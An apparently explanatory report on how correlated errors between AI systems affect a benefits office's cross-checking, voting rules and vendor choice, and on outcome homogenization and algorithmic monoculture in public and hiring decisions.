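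Ghanem proposes a way to measure how much two systems' blind spots overlap. The office would plant known errors in a set of recommendations, then compare the share of the first system's own errors that the reviewing system misses with the share of planted errors it misses. If it misses 40% of the first system's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 4, whereas independent systems would have a ratio of 1. The ratio is meaningful only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The office could then give the reviewing system a separate database and see whether the ratio falls.

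### What keeps models apart

Some developers' models remain quite distinct. The table shows how closely several models resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the tests by Yang and colleagues, who had another model rate the similarity of the responses.

| Model | Same choice of optional steps as Claude | Similarity of responses, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 81.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 82.6% | 3.65 |
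| GLM-4.6 (Zhipu) | 80.4% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 71.3% | 2.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71.9% | 2.60 |
| Doubao 1.6, high setting (ByteDance) | 68.5% | 2.87 |

Small gaps in the middle column mean little, since Doubao itself reached about 77% on its lower settings. But its responses were unlike Claude's on every setting. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, ByteDance barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* also lists Doubao, Claude and Gemini as exceptions to the strong signs of distillation in most models.

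Training language also affects how similar models are. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models also trained on one of eight other languages. Adding the second language changed how the models represented English by more than the usual variation between training runs, even when both kinds of model were trained on the same English documents. A model from a country whose main language isn't English might therefore fail on different claims, although the study measured representations, not errors. National origin alone is a poor guide to how much models differ. In *TokenPrint*'s comparison, models from different Chinese developers were so similar that it could not reliably identify those distilled from DeepSeek's models.

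Developers also set different rules for how their models should behave, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. These rules affect what a model refuses to do and how it handles conflicting instructions. They probably have less effect on whether it reads a payslip correctly.

Different training data would address the problem more directly, and enough of it exists to train a model. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large collection of openly licensed and public-domain text that has less than 2% of its pages in common with the 1,000 most frequent sites in FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text. Building an accurate model from such material is difficult. The small models that Hossain and colleagues tested shared few errors with frontier models but were much less accurate. A specialised system has a better chance on a narrow task. For example, one trained on the office's own records of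 payslips and verified incomes might read payslips as well as a frontier model and fail on different ones, provided nobody had used a frontier model to label the records.

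## Ways of combining several systems, and when they help

A second system that fails on different claims helps the office only if it has a rule for combining the systems' recommendations into one decision. The rule affects how many errors remain, whether claimants or taxpayers bear them, and how many files caseworkers have to read.

### Majority and weighted votes

In a majority vote every system has the same influence, so two poor systems can outvote a good one. Suppose one system is wrong on 1% of claims and two others on 10% each, all independently. Out of 100,000 claims a year, the vote is wrong on about 1,180, compared with 1,000 for the best system alone.

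A test on national law had a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from giving models the legal sources, not from consensus.

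Shared errors are only part of the explanation. The models' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with an average of about 75%, so the vote did much better than a typical member and beat 11 of the 15. It lost to the best model partly because weak and strong models had equal votes. The 98.4% also exaggerates how much the group knew, because fifteen systems guessing at random would include the right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. The models also answered from memory, and two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the researchers had not supplied. An office can avoid this problem by giving its systems the statute and the file.

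The usual remedy for unequal accuracy is a weighted vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which a system with accuracy p has a vote worth

log(p / (1 − p)).

If the systems err independently, these weights produce the fewest errors. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that a simple majority is best when all the systems are equally accurate. In the example above, the system that is 99% accurate gets a weight of 4.6 and the other two get 2.2 each. The combined answer is therefore always the best system's answer, and the office could avoid paying for the other two.

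If the best system is only 97% accurate, its weight falls to 3.5, and the other two can outvote it when they agree. If the systems' errors are independent, the office makes about 1,540 wrong decisions, compared with 3,000 using the best system alone. But if the two weaker systems are near-copies of each other, the formula in effect counts the same answer twice. That answer almost always prevails, and the office makes about 10,000 wrong decisions.

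Weighting votes has also worked poorly in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested several schemes on panels of models that judged text. On three datasets the best single judge beat every scheme, including a vote weighted by accuracy. Weights designed to offset shared errors helped on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another. However, an office can identify the best judge only if it has cases with known answers.

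### Unanimity to refuse a claim

A majority vote treats refusing a valid claim and paying an invalid one as equally bad. An office that considers wrongful refusal worse could refuse a claim only if all three systems recommend it, and pay every other claim.

Suppose that 80,000 of the 100,000 claims are valid, and that each system is wrong on 5% of valid claims and 5% of invalid ones. One system alone would wrongly refuse 4,000 claimants and wrongly pay 1,000. If the three systems err independently, the unanimity rule cuts wrongful refusals to 10 but raises wrongful payments to about 2,850. Correlated errors remove much of the rule's protection against wrongful refusal. With a correlation of 0.5, modelled by the common draw used earlier, about 2,000 claimants are still wrongly refused and about 1,930 are wrongly paid.

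If an office uses three AI systems and grants a claim when any one of them approves it, adding vendors makes wrongful payments more likely, because one system's mistake is enough to let an invalid claim through. A single system that approves nearly everything would make the other two irrelevant. The office could avoid this by sending claims on which the systems disagree to a caseworker, which turns the rule into a form of cross-checking.

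### Referring disagreements to a caseworker

In cross-checking, a caseworker decides the claims on which two systems disagree. The earlier formula for error correlation, rearranged, gives the share of claims that two systems with error rate p both get wrong:

p² + ρ(p − p²).

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.25% + 0.5 × 4.75% = 2.625%, or 2,625 undetected errors. Each system makes another 2,375 errors that the other does not, so caseworkers receive 4,750 files. The table compares this rule with the others.

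| Rule | Wrong decisions, independent errors | Wrong decisions, ρ = 0.5 | Files for caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 725 | 2,860 | 0 |
| Unanimity of three to refuse | 2,860 | 3,930 | 0 |
| Two systems, disagreements referred | 250 | 2,625 | 9,500 if independent, 4,750 if ρ = 0.5 |

The last row assumes that caseworkers resolve every disagreement correctly. If they are right 90% of the time, the totals rise to 1,200 and 3,100.

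Referral makes good use of caseworkers' time. The first system, which the office would have followed if it had no second one, is wrong in half of the files that caseworkers receive. If they reviewed claims at random instead, they would find an error in one file out of 20. This tenfold advantage is the same at any correlation below 1, but the correlation determines how many errors never reach caseworkers.

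Some studies support using disagreement in this way. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google labelled 825 remarks that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their labels were. Models from different providers also disagreed much more than models from the same provider, while asking a model to imitate different experts produced little variation. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation, in which the second model writes no answer of its own. Software records the probability that the second model assigns to the first model's answer and flags the least probable answers for review.

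Many of the referred files will be hard for people too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 models disagreed much more on texts that also divided two human coders. A file that turns on whether a claimant and a lodger are a couple would probably end up in the same queue as one with a misread payslip. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which used four models to analyse public comments, treats disagreement partly as a sign that a comment is open to interpretation, and directs human effort to those comments. A benefits office might send disputes about facts to caseworkers and disputes about the meaning of a rule to its lawyers.

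Agreement, by contrast, can be a poor sign of accuracy. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models marked psychology assignments from three British universities. All three gave weak work too many marks and strong work too few, and averaging their marks did not remove this bias. They erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with 18.8% if their errors had been independent. They agreed with each other most at the university where their marks were least accurate. Part of the overlap comes from the human marks used for comparison, since one unusually generous marker makes all three models look harsh. But the models' errors still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78 after the researchers controlled for the human mark.

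A second system can also review the first one's written reasoning instead of deciding the claim afresh. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. An office that pairs a strong system with a cheap reviewer may therefore gain little, even if the reviewer comes from another vendor.

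### When a mixed group beats its best member

Groups of different models sometimes beat their best member, but not often. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models and tested them on 356 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote beat the group's best member in 10% of groups. This comparison favors the best member, because Kim identified it using the same questions. When Kim used half of the questions to pick the best member and the other half to test it, the vote won in 19% of groups. Among groups of similar accuracy, those whose members shared more errors tended to gain less from voting.

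Ali (2026) explains why wins are rare in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*. Suppose the office's best system is wrong on 5,000 claims and a second system is wrong on 8,000, including 3,000 that both get wrong. The second system could correct 2,000 of the best system's errors, but it could also spoil 5,000 of its correct answers. The difference between these numbers always equals the difference in the systems' total errors, here 3,000. A combined vote therefore helps only if the share of those 2,000 errors it corrects is more than 2.5 times the share of those 5,000 correct answers it spoils.

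A vote between two systems can do this if each answers every question many times, because the second system then changes the result mainly on questions where the first gives inconsistent answers. Ali had ten open-weight models answer each question 24 times and gave the weaker model in each pair 40% of the vote. On 3,000 graduate-level questions, the average pair's vote was right in 33.8% of the cases where only the weaker model was right, and wrong in 16.5% of the cases where only the stronger model was right. At these rates, the office would correct about 680 errors and add about 830. If the second system were as accurate as the first and still shared 3,000 errors with it, the office would correct about 680 and add only 330.

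Adding the second model improved accuracy in 20 of the 45 pairs, by at most 2.7 percentage points. The largest gains came from pairing models of similar accuracy that failed on different questions. On 98 digital forensics tasks, where the models' accuracy differed more, only 7 pairs gained and the average pair lost 3.5 points. Chen also found that a diverse group of models beat repeated answers from one model when the models were similar in quality.

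The office could try to avoid spoiled answers by predicting which system to trust on each claim. Chen tried four ways of doing this with 15 models, and none meaningfully improved accuracy. The best raised it from 90.1% to 90.6%, well within the margin of error. In another, a language model received a summary of every model's strengths and chose the best overall model for every question. It is apparently hard to predict from a question's wording which model will get it right.

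Combining systems can be worthwhile even if the group only matches its best member. In the marking study, the average of the three models' marks was about as accurate as the best model at each university, but the best model differed between universities and between measures of accuracy. Corsi and colleagues call this insurance against choosing the wrong model. An office with few reliable test cases, or with a changing mix of claims, may value this insurance more than an office that already knows which system is best.

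### Different families with the same errors

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested directly whether a model from another family makes different errors. They gave four open-weight models 300 claims and the same evidence, and asked them to classify each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information.

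Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B had the most similar errors of any two models, although they came from different companies. Their errors overlapped by 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, compared with 0.52 for Qwen 27B and the smaller Qwen 9B. The two larger models both tended to answer "not enough information" where the small one gave a verdict. For example, one claim named two men who had gone to jail for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the jail sentence without naming the men. Both larger models answered "not enough information", while the small one accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. Overall, the small model was right on 186 claims, compared with 156 and 157 for the larger two.

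The researchers then added a second stage. Some models proposed quotations for or against the claim, and another model, the auditor, judged what each quotation proved without seeing which side had proposed it. This precaution matters because, according to earlier research that Pavlíček and colleagues cite, a score shown to a judging model influences its judgement even if it is told to ignore the score. If the second stage reached a verdict, that verdict replaced the first model's.

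| First model | Auditor in the second stage | Overlap between the two stages' errors | Gain over the first model, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 0.34 | 10.0 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B, with a third family proposing some quotations | 0.49 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | 0.54 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 0.56 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 0.65 | 3.0 |

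The gain was largest where the errors overlapped least and smallest where they overlapped most. Pavlíček and colleagues call this an observation, not a law, and even the observation should be read cautiously, because the two smallest gains came from the only arrangements that began with Qwen 9B, which had fewer errors to correct. Only one of the four arrangements that began with Qwen 27B stands out, and it got 186 claims right, as many as Qwen 9B got right alone in a fraction of the time. The second stage also replaced about 4 to 5 of every 100 correct verdicts with wrong ones.

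A simpler method worked as well. Asking Qwen 9B five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its score from 186 to 196. Before paying for a second vendor, the office should test how much this method improves its first system's results.

### Measured independence as a purchasing test

If a vendor's name is a poor guide to its system's errors, the office has to measure for itself how much the systems' errors overlap. Ghanem proposes requiring this measurement before one system is relied on to check another. The measure is the coincident-failure ratio described earlier, which compares how often the reviewing system misses the first system's own errors with how often it misses planted ones.

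The office would repeat the test whenever either vendor changed or fine-tuned its model, because an update can change the overlap without changing either system's accuracy. It would report a separate ratio for each type of error, since a system might check arithmetic well but medical evidence poorly. It would also keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, so that nobody could tune a system to pass. An accountable official would decide what ratio is acceptable and record the decision. The office's contracts could require vendors to announce updates and keep the old version running until the new test is finished.

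Ghanem wrote the proposal for software security and reports no trial of it. A benefits office would find it hard to estimate a separate ratio for each type of error. Suppose officials review 1,000 claims and find that the first system made 50 errors, 20 of which the second system misses. The second system also misses 20 of 200 planted errors. The ratio of the two miss rates, 40% and 10%, is 4, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.3 to 6.8. If the 50 errors fell into five types, there would be about ten of each, too few to say much about any one type.

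The same sample can help the office choose between bidders. Suppose its present system is wrong on 5,000 claims. Bidder B's system is wrong on 4,500, including 3,000 that the present system also gets wrong. Bidder C's is wrong on 6,000, but the present system gets only 1,500 of those wrong.

| Second system | Its own errors | Errors that both systems make | Files for caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
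| Bidder B | 4,500 | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| Bidder C | 6,000 | 1,500 | 8,000 |

C would let caseworkers catch 3,500 of the present system's errors instead of 2,000, but they would have to handle another 4,500 files a year. B is more accurate and would be the better choice if the office wanted to replace its present system.

### Coded rules, older models and caseworkers

The second opinion can come from ordinary code instead of a language model. Programmers can code the limits, dates and rates in benefits law, as in the simple income check described earlier. For example, if a third of the 2,625 undetected errors came from misapplied limits, such a program could catch about 875 of them.

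Its weakness is limited coverage. Ghanem makes this point about programs that search software for known kinds of flaw, which miss anything they weren't written to find. Similarly, a program that applies income limits cannot decide whether two people live as a couple. It also needs someone or something to supply the income figure, and if a language model misreads that figure from a payslip, the program will apply the correct rule to the wrong number.

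Older kinds of statistical model offer broader coverage but usually make more mistakes. Suppose the office trains one on its past decisions, and it is wrong on 15% of claims, with errors independent of the language model's. Cross-checking with it would leave only 750 errors undetected, compared with 2,625 for a second language model with a correlation of 0.5. But caseworkers would receive 18,500 files instead of 4,750, and would find one of the first system's errors in every four or five files instead of every two. The model would also learn to repeat the mistakes caseworkers made in those past decisions.

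Evidence on such mixtures is limited. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) combined a language model with smaller models that classify text but do not write it. The language model and one of the smaller models disagreed on 14.2% of examples, with a range of 4.1% to 26.8% across tasks. According to the paper, these differences let a vote correct individual models' mistakes. But online shopping searches are very different from benefits claims, and the smaller models, like the language model, learned from large amounts of text.

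Caseworkers can use information that no system has, for instance by phoning the claimant or the employer. But they also disagree with one another. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the correlation between first and second human markers' marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. Adding a person also does not reliably improve on a good system. Ali cites an analysis of 370 results in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

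### Over-trust, cost and delay

Caseworkers who see a recommendation first may adopt its mistakes. Ghanem draws on research showing that people who supervise a usually reliable machine stop checking it properly, that experts do this as well as novices, and that training does not fix this. Some experiments suggest that it helps to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In the benefits office, a caseworker would decide a referred claim from the file alone, without knowing which system had recommended what. Managers could also add files with known errors to the queue and track how many of the errors caseworkers catch.

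Claims on which the systems agree present a bigger risk, because a note that two systems agree looks like strong evidence. If the systems' errors were independent, only 0.28% of agreed recommendations would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, 2.8% would be wrong, but the note would look the same. Careful officials who decided a random sample of 1,000 agreed claims afresh would find about 3 errors in the first case and about 28 in the second.

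Running more models costs little compared with having caseworkers review the referred files. In the fact-checking study, a vote of five took 192 seconds per claim instead of 46 and used about five times as much text processing. If a caseworker needs half an hour for each referred file, 4,750 files take 2,375 hours a year, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs.

Delay depends on whether the office has enough caseworkers. At 4,750 files a year, about 91 arrive each week. If caseworkers can handle only 80, the backlog reaches about 590 files after a year, and a newly referred file waits more than seven weeks. Some claimants will be waiting even though the first system alone would have paid them correctly and immediately. Managers could shorten the queue by choosing a second system that disagrees with the first less often, but unless that system is also more accurate, more errors would go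 undetected.

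## When the same people are failed by many public bodies

Most people deal with more than one public body. Someone on a low income may ask one agency for income support, another for help with rent and a third for free prescriptions, and all three may use AI to read the same payslips. Researchers call it outcome homogenization when the same people receive the same bad outcome from many decision-makers more often than would happen by chance.

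### Measuring outcome homogenization

In 2022, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and three other researchers proposed a measure that divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means that the failures coincide only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to support from all three agencies, and each agency wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the errors are independent, all three agencies refuse 12.5 of these people on average. With the common draw used earlier, which makes the agencies all right or all wrong on half of the cases, all three refuse about 2,510, or about 200 times as many.

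| Agencies that wrongly refuse the person | People, independent errors | People, half of cases share one draw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85,740 | 90,370 |
| One | 13,540 | 6,770 |
| Two | 710 | 360 |
| All three | 12.5 | 2,510 |

The agencies make 15,000 wrongful refusals in both columns, but shared errors concentrate them on fewer people. About 14,260 people lose at least one kind of support if the errors are independent, compared with about 9,630 if they are shared. Losing all three, though, is probably much more than three times as bad as losing one, since a person who still has income support can buy food while appealing the refusal of help with rent.

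The ratio is hard to compare between settings because its maximum depends on the error rate. Three identical systems that are each wrong on 5% of cases have a ratio of 400. If they are wrong on 30% of cases, the ratio is only 11, even though their errors overlap just as completely. It therefore helps to also report the share of the most accurate system's errors that all the others make too.

### Failures shared by commercial systems

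The 2022 study tested whether decision-makers that share components fail the same people more often. On standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably increased this homogenization. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so agencies that compare only their refusal rates by race or sex could miss much of it. Results were mixed for sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, and depended partly on how the researchers adapted it. Two agencies whose products run on the same foundation model may therefore fail the same people.

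The follow-up, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), used a 2020–2022 audit of commercial services from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The services recognized emotions in faces, understood spoken commands or judged whether a text was positive. Three services were compared on each of eleven datasets, and on every dataset all three failed together more often than independent services would have. The table shows four of the datasets, with the last three columns calculated from the published error rates.

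| Task (dataset) | All three services wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio | Share of the best service's errors that all three make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4 | 54% |
| Positive or negative text (IMDB) | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 | 32% |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 | 59% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 | 53% |

For both the speech and the face services, a person whom the best service failed had roughly an even chance of getting a correct result from at least one of the others. The chances were similar even though the ratio alone makes the speech services look far more alike than the face services.

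Better systems did not help these people much. Toups and colleagues examined every case in which one service became noticeably more accurate from one year to the next. On average, both rivals also made 27% of the errors that the service could have fixed, but fixing these shared errors accounted for only 10% of its improvement. In one case, Amazon's service fixed its errors on 78 texts that all three services had got wrong, but began to fail on 78 others that both rivals were also getting wrong. If the three agencies' vendors improved in a similar way, average error rates would fall, but people whom all three agencies refuse would notice little change.

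Some of this overlap arises because certain cases are hard for every model. Toups and colleagues calculated that they could roughly reproduce their results by assuming that about a quarter of the cases were 3.5 times as hard as average. They still prefer to compare the overlap with what independent failures would produce, because what is hard for a model may be easy for a person, and human labellers agreed on some of the faces that all three services misread. Jo and colleagues, whose reanalysis removed much of the apparent similarity between language models, would object that how much homogenization there seems to be then depends on the choice of baseline. But that choice doesn't change the harm to a person whom all three agencies refuse.

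### Job applicants rejected everywhere

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real decisions, covers 4.2 million job applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play short online games and uses the results to decide whether to recommend them. On average, pymetrics declined to recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers usually rejected those without human review.

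Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were turned down for all ten. Of those who applied for four, 10% were turned down for all four, according to the researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026). If every application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the figures would be about 0.02% for ten applications and 3% for four. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others. It is also rough because people who find a job stop applying, so those who apply ten times will include many whom employers keep rejecting.

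Bommasani and colleagues avoided the second problem by running the vendor's models on applicants' stored results to simulate what would have happened if they had applied elsewhere. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. But applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. One reason is that 42 of the models served more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of those companies was certain to be rejected by the others that used the same model. The vendor also kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications.

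The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. There, assuming that firms decided independently gave a very accurate prediction of the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied. The contrast probably overstates the effect of the shared vendor, because the invented applicants used in such experiments are likely to differ from one another less than real ones do. The study also doesn't show how many of the rejections were mistakes, since nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

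If employers bought from different vendors, fewer applicants might be rejected everywhere, but a simulation suggests that many still would be. Kim and colleagues, who measured how often language models give the same wrong answer, also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms advertised the same job and each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. When all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants got no interview. When 20 firms used 20 different models, about 20% got none. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the models were right to rate them low. The models dated from 2024 or earlier.

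*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions, and found that the models were similar but rarely all failed the same person. Even a single model gave somewhat different answers when the instructions changed. The number of models may explain part of the difference from the hiring simulation, since one model in 50 may be right by luck. The result may therefore not apply to people who need help with the rent, because they can't apply to 50 agencies.

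### When an arbitrary decision becomes unfair

In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman examined why such exclusion is wrong. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of research on equally accurate models that make different decisions, they argue that an arbitrary hiring decision is not in itself a legal or moral wrong. People rejected by one employer for a pointless reason can apply to the next. The exclusion becomes wrong when many employers use the same algorithm and so shut the same people out of a whole field of work for the same pointless reason. Creel has since argued that those people could reasonably reject the whole system if an alternative that imposed little burden would exclude fewer people. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its choices.

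Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of jobs determines how many people go without one. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten are left out whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Using different algorithms changes only who those ten are. If each firm has one job and prefers a different person, even someone whom every algorithm ranks second can end up jobless.

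They also argue that using different algorithms does not necessarily protect minorities. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, using a single algorithm is sure to shut one group out, while a mixture might not. But if no algorithm is that biased, a single one will always leave somebody from each group with a job, while a mixture could still exclude a whole group by accident. They add that bias is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

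They also consider whether using different algorithms is fairer because it gives more people some chance of a job. A system that gives everyone a chance can still be less fair than one that doesn't. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first comes closer to what they deserve than tossing a coin.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply has force when a government service has a fixed number of places, as with social housing or seats at a popular school. If one family wrongly loses a flat, another family gets it. But everyone who meets the conditions for income support is entitled to it, no matter how many people qualify. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, using different algorithms would leave fewer people without a job. They dismiss this case because it assumes that more jobs are available. Under benefits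 law, more people can receive support if more qualify, so their main objection doesn't apply to the three agencies.

Randomness is also a poor remedy when people are entitled to a benefit. A lottery can be fair when two families have equal claims to one flat, but everyone who meets the conditions for income support should receive it. Adding a little randomness to each agency's decisions would spread the refusals among more claimants, and refusing anyone eligible would still be wrong.

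### Whether sharing one accurate system makes decisions worse

Governments often have a good reason to give every agency the same system, because it is the most accurate one available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can make the agencies' decisions worse overall. In their model, two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left. Each firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate one available to both.

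Suppose two government departments, one after the other, each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is suitable. Each department's own panel ranks the suitable applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. A vendor's software does better, with 54%, 28% and 18%. If both departments use the software, they miss the suitable applicant whenever it ranks that person last, which is 18% of the time. If each uses its own panel, they miss the suitable applicant only when the first panel picks someone else (50%) and the second panel then picks the wrong one of the remaining two (35%), which happens 17.5% of the time. The less accurate panels do slightly better together because the second panel judges the remaining applicants independently, whereas the software's second choice comes from the same ranking that put the wrong person first.

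Neither department has a reason to give up the software, however. If both use it, each has a 41% chance of hiring the suitable applicant. If one went back to its panel while the other kept the software, its chance would fall to 40%. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that such a trap exists for any level of human accuracy under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm that chooses after its competitor must also do better when that competitor ranks less accurately.

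The loss in the example is half a percentage point, and later work suggests that such losses are usually limited. Hedden and Raghavan cite a bound showing that firms free to choose between shared and independent rankings achieve at least half of the best possible total value, and normally much more. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. These results assume that firms will look for independent information when doing so benefits them. An agency can't do this if it must use the system chosen by a central purchasing office.

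*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extended the model to many firms and let applicants choose between offers. If every firm uses the same score, an applicant who gets one offer gets them all and can take the best. If the firms score applicants independently, offers are spread over more people, who must often accept a firm they like less. So on average, applicants get jobs they like more when the firms share one algorithm. The firms do better with independent scores, provided very large scoring errors are rare. With enough firms scoring independently, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, because a strong applicant is nearly certain to score well with at least one firm.

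Similarly, when school admissions use a lottery to break ties, more children get their first choice if each child has one number for all schools than if each school draws a new one, as Peng and Garg note. A shared system also reduces the advantage of people who can apply to many places. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, an applicant who made 30 applications instead of one was about twice as likely to get a job if all the firms used the same model, and about seven times as likely if they ranked people at random. This is a benefit of monoculture for a government that worries about parents who know how to work the system. But Peng and Garg assume a fixed number of places, and they say their results don't address racial or social bias that a shared algorithm could spread.

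In the same simulation, firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models' ratings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. The recent models' greater accuracy outweighed their similarity. A government that deliberately gave some agencies a weaker system to make their errors differ could easily lose more than it gained.

### Citizens who cannot go elsewhere

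Toups and colleagues point out that someone failed by only one system can often find an alternative, for example by asking a second doctor or changing banks. A claimant has no second benefits office to go to, so the usual substitute is an appeal. The value of that appeal depends on who or what reconsiders the claim.

Suppose the benefits office refuses 4,000 valid claims and all 4,000 claimants ask for a review. If the same model reads the same files again, it will repeat nearly all of its mistakes. A second vendor's model whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's would repeat about 2,100 of them, and an independent reviewer with the same 5% error rate would repeat only 200. Having an official sign the review may not change much if the official works from the first model's summary. A second vendor's model is therefore more useful for reviews than the first model, but a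 caseworker who reads the original documents and can phone the employer is likely to be better than either.

Agencies can also spread an error without sharing a model. Suppose the housing agency accepts the income figure recorded by the benefits office, so that claimants don't have to send in their payslips twice. One misread payslip then costs the claimant both payments, even if the agencies use different vendors. Different vendors would help only if each vendor's system read the payslip independently and someone investigated when the figures differed.

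The state has a similar problem as an employer. As of May 2023, eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used hiring algorithms from the same vendor, HireVue, according to Bommasani and colleagues. An applicant rejected by one agency may well encounter the same vendor's software at the next. That doesn't prove that the same people fail everywhere, since the agencies may use different models or give the results little weight.

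Shared errors can also hide the evidence that would correct them. Hedden and Raghavan think this is perhaps the best objection to monoculture. In their simulations, people repeatedly choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who sees that record may abandon it for good. Society identified the better option more often when people were split into separate groups that did not see each other's results. Similarly, if benefits agencies all refuse claims that rest on an unfamiliar kind of contract, none of them will learn how many of those claims were valid. Even if every agency used the same system, they could find out by having officials investigate a random sample of refusals.

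Toups and colleagues observe that a company usually can't see what other companies decided about the same person, and that nobody is responsible for people whom all of them fail. A government has an advantage over private employers because it could link its agencies' records, if privacy law allows it. Suppose officials sampled 1,000 people entitled to support from all three agencies and checked the three decisions on each. They would probably find nobody whom all three had wrongly refused if errors were independent, but about 25 such people with the common draw.

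### Biases that several vendors share

A modest bias at each agency becomes a large one among the people whom every agency fails. Suppose the three agencies use different vendors but all wrongly refuse people at the error rates used earlier, 9% for those with foreign-language papers and 4% for everyone else, with independent errors within each group. People with foreign-language papers are then 2.25 times as likely as others to be wrongly refused by any one agency, and about 11 times as likely to be wrongly refused by all three. They make up a fifth of the population but nearly three-quarters of those wrongly refused by all three.

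In a medical example, Toups and colleagues compared two separately developed models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, some of them malignant. On the darkest skin, both models were wrong together 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors had been independent, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The two dermatologists failed together even more than the models did, but to about the same extent for every skin tone. Replacing the dermatologists with two models could therefore reduce shared errors overall but make a second opinion less useful to patients with dark skin than to others.

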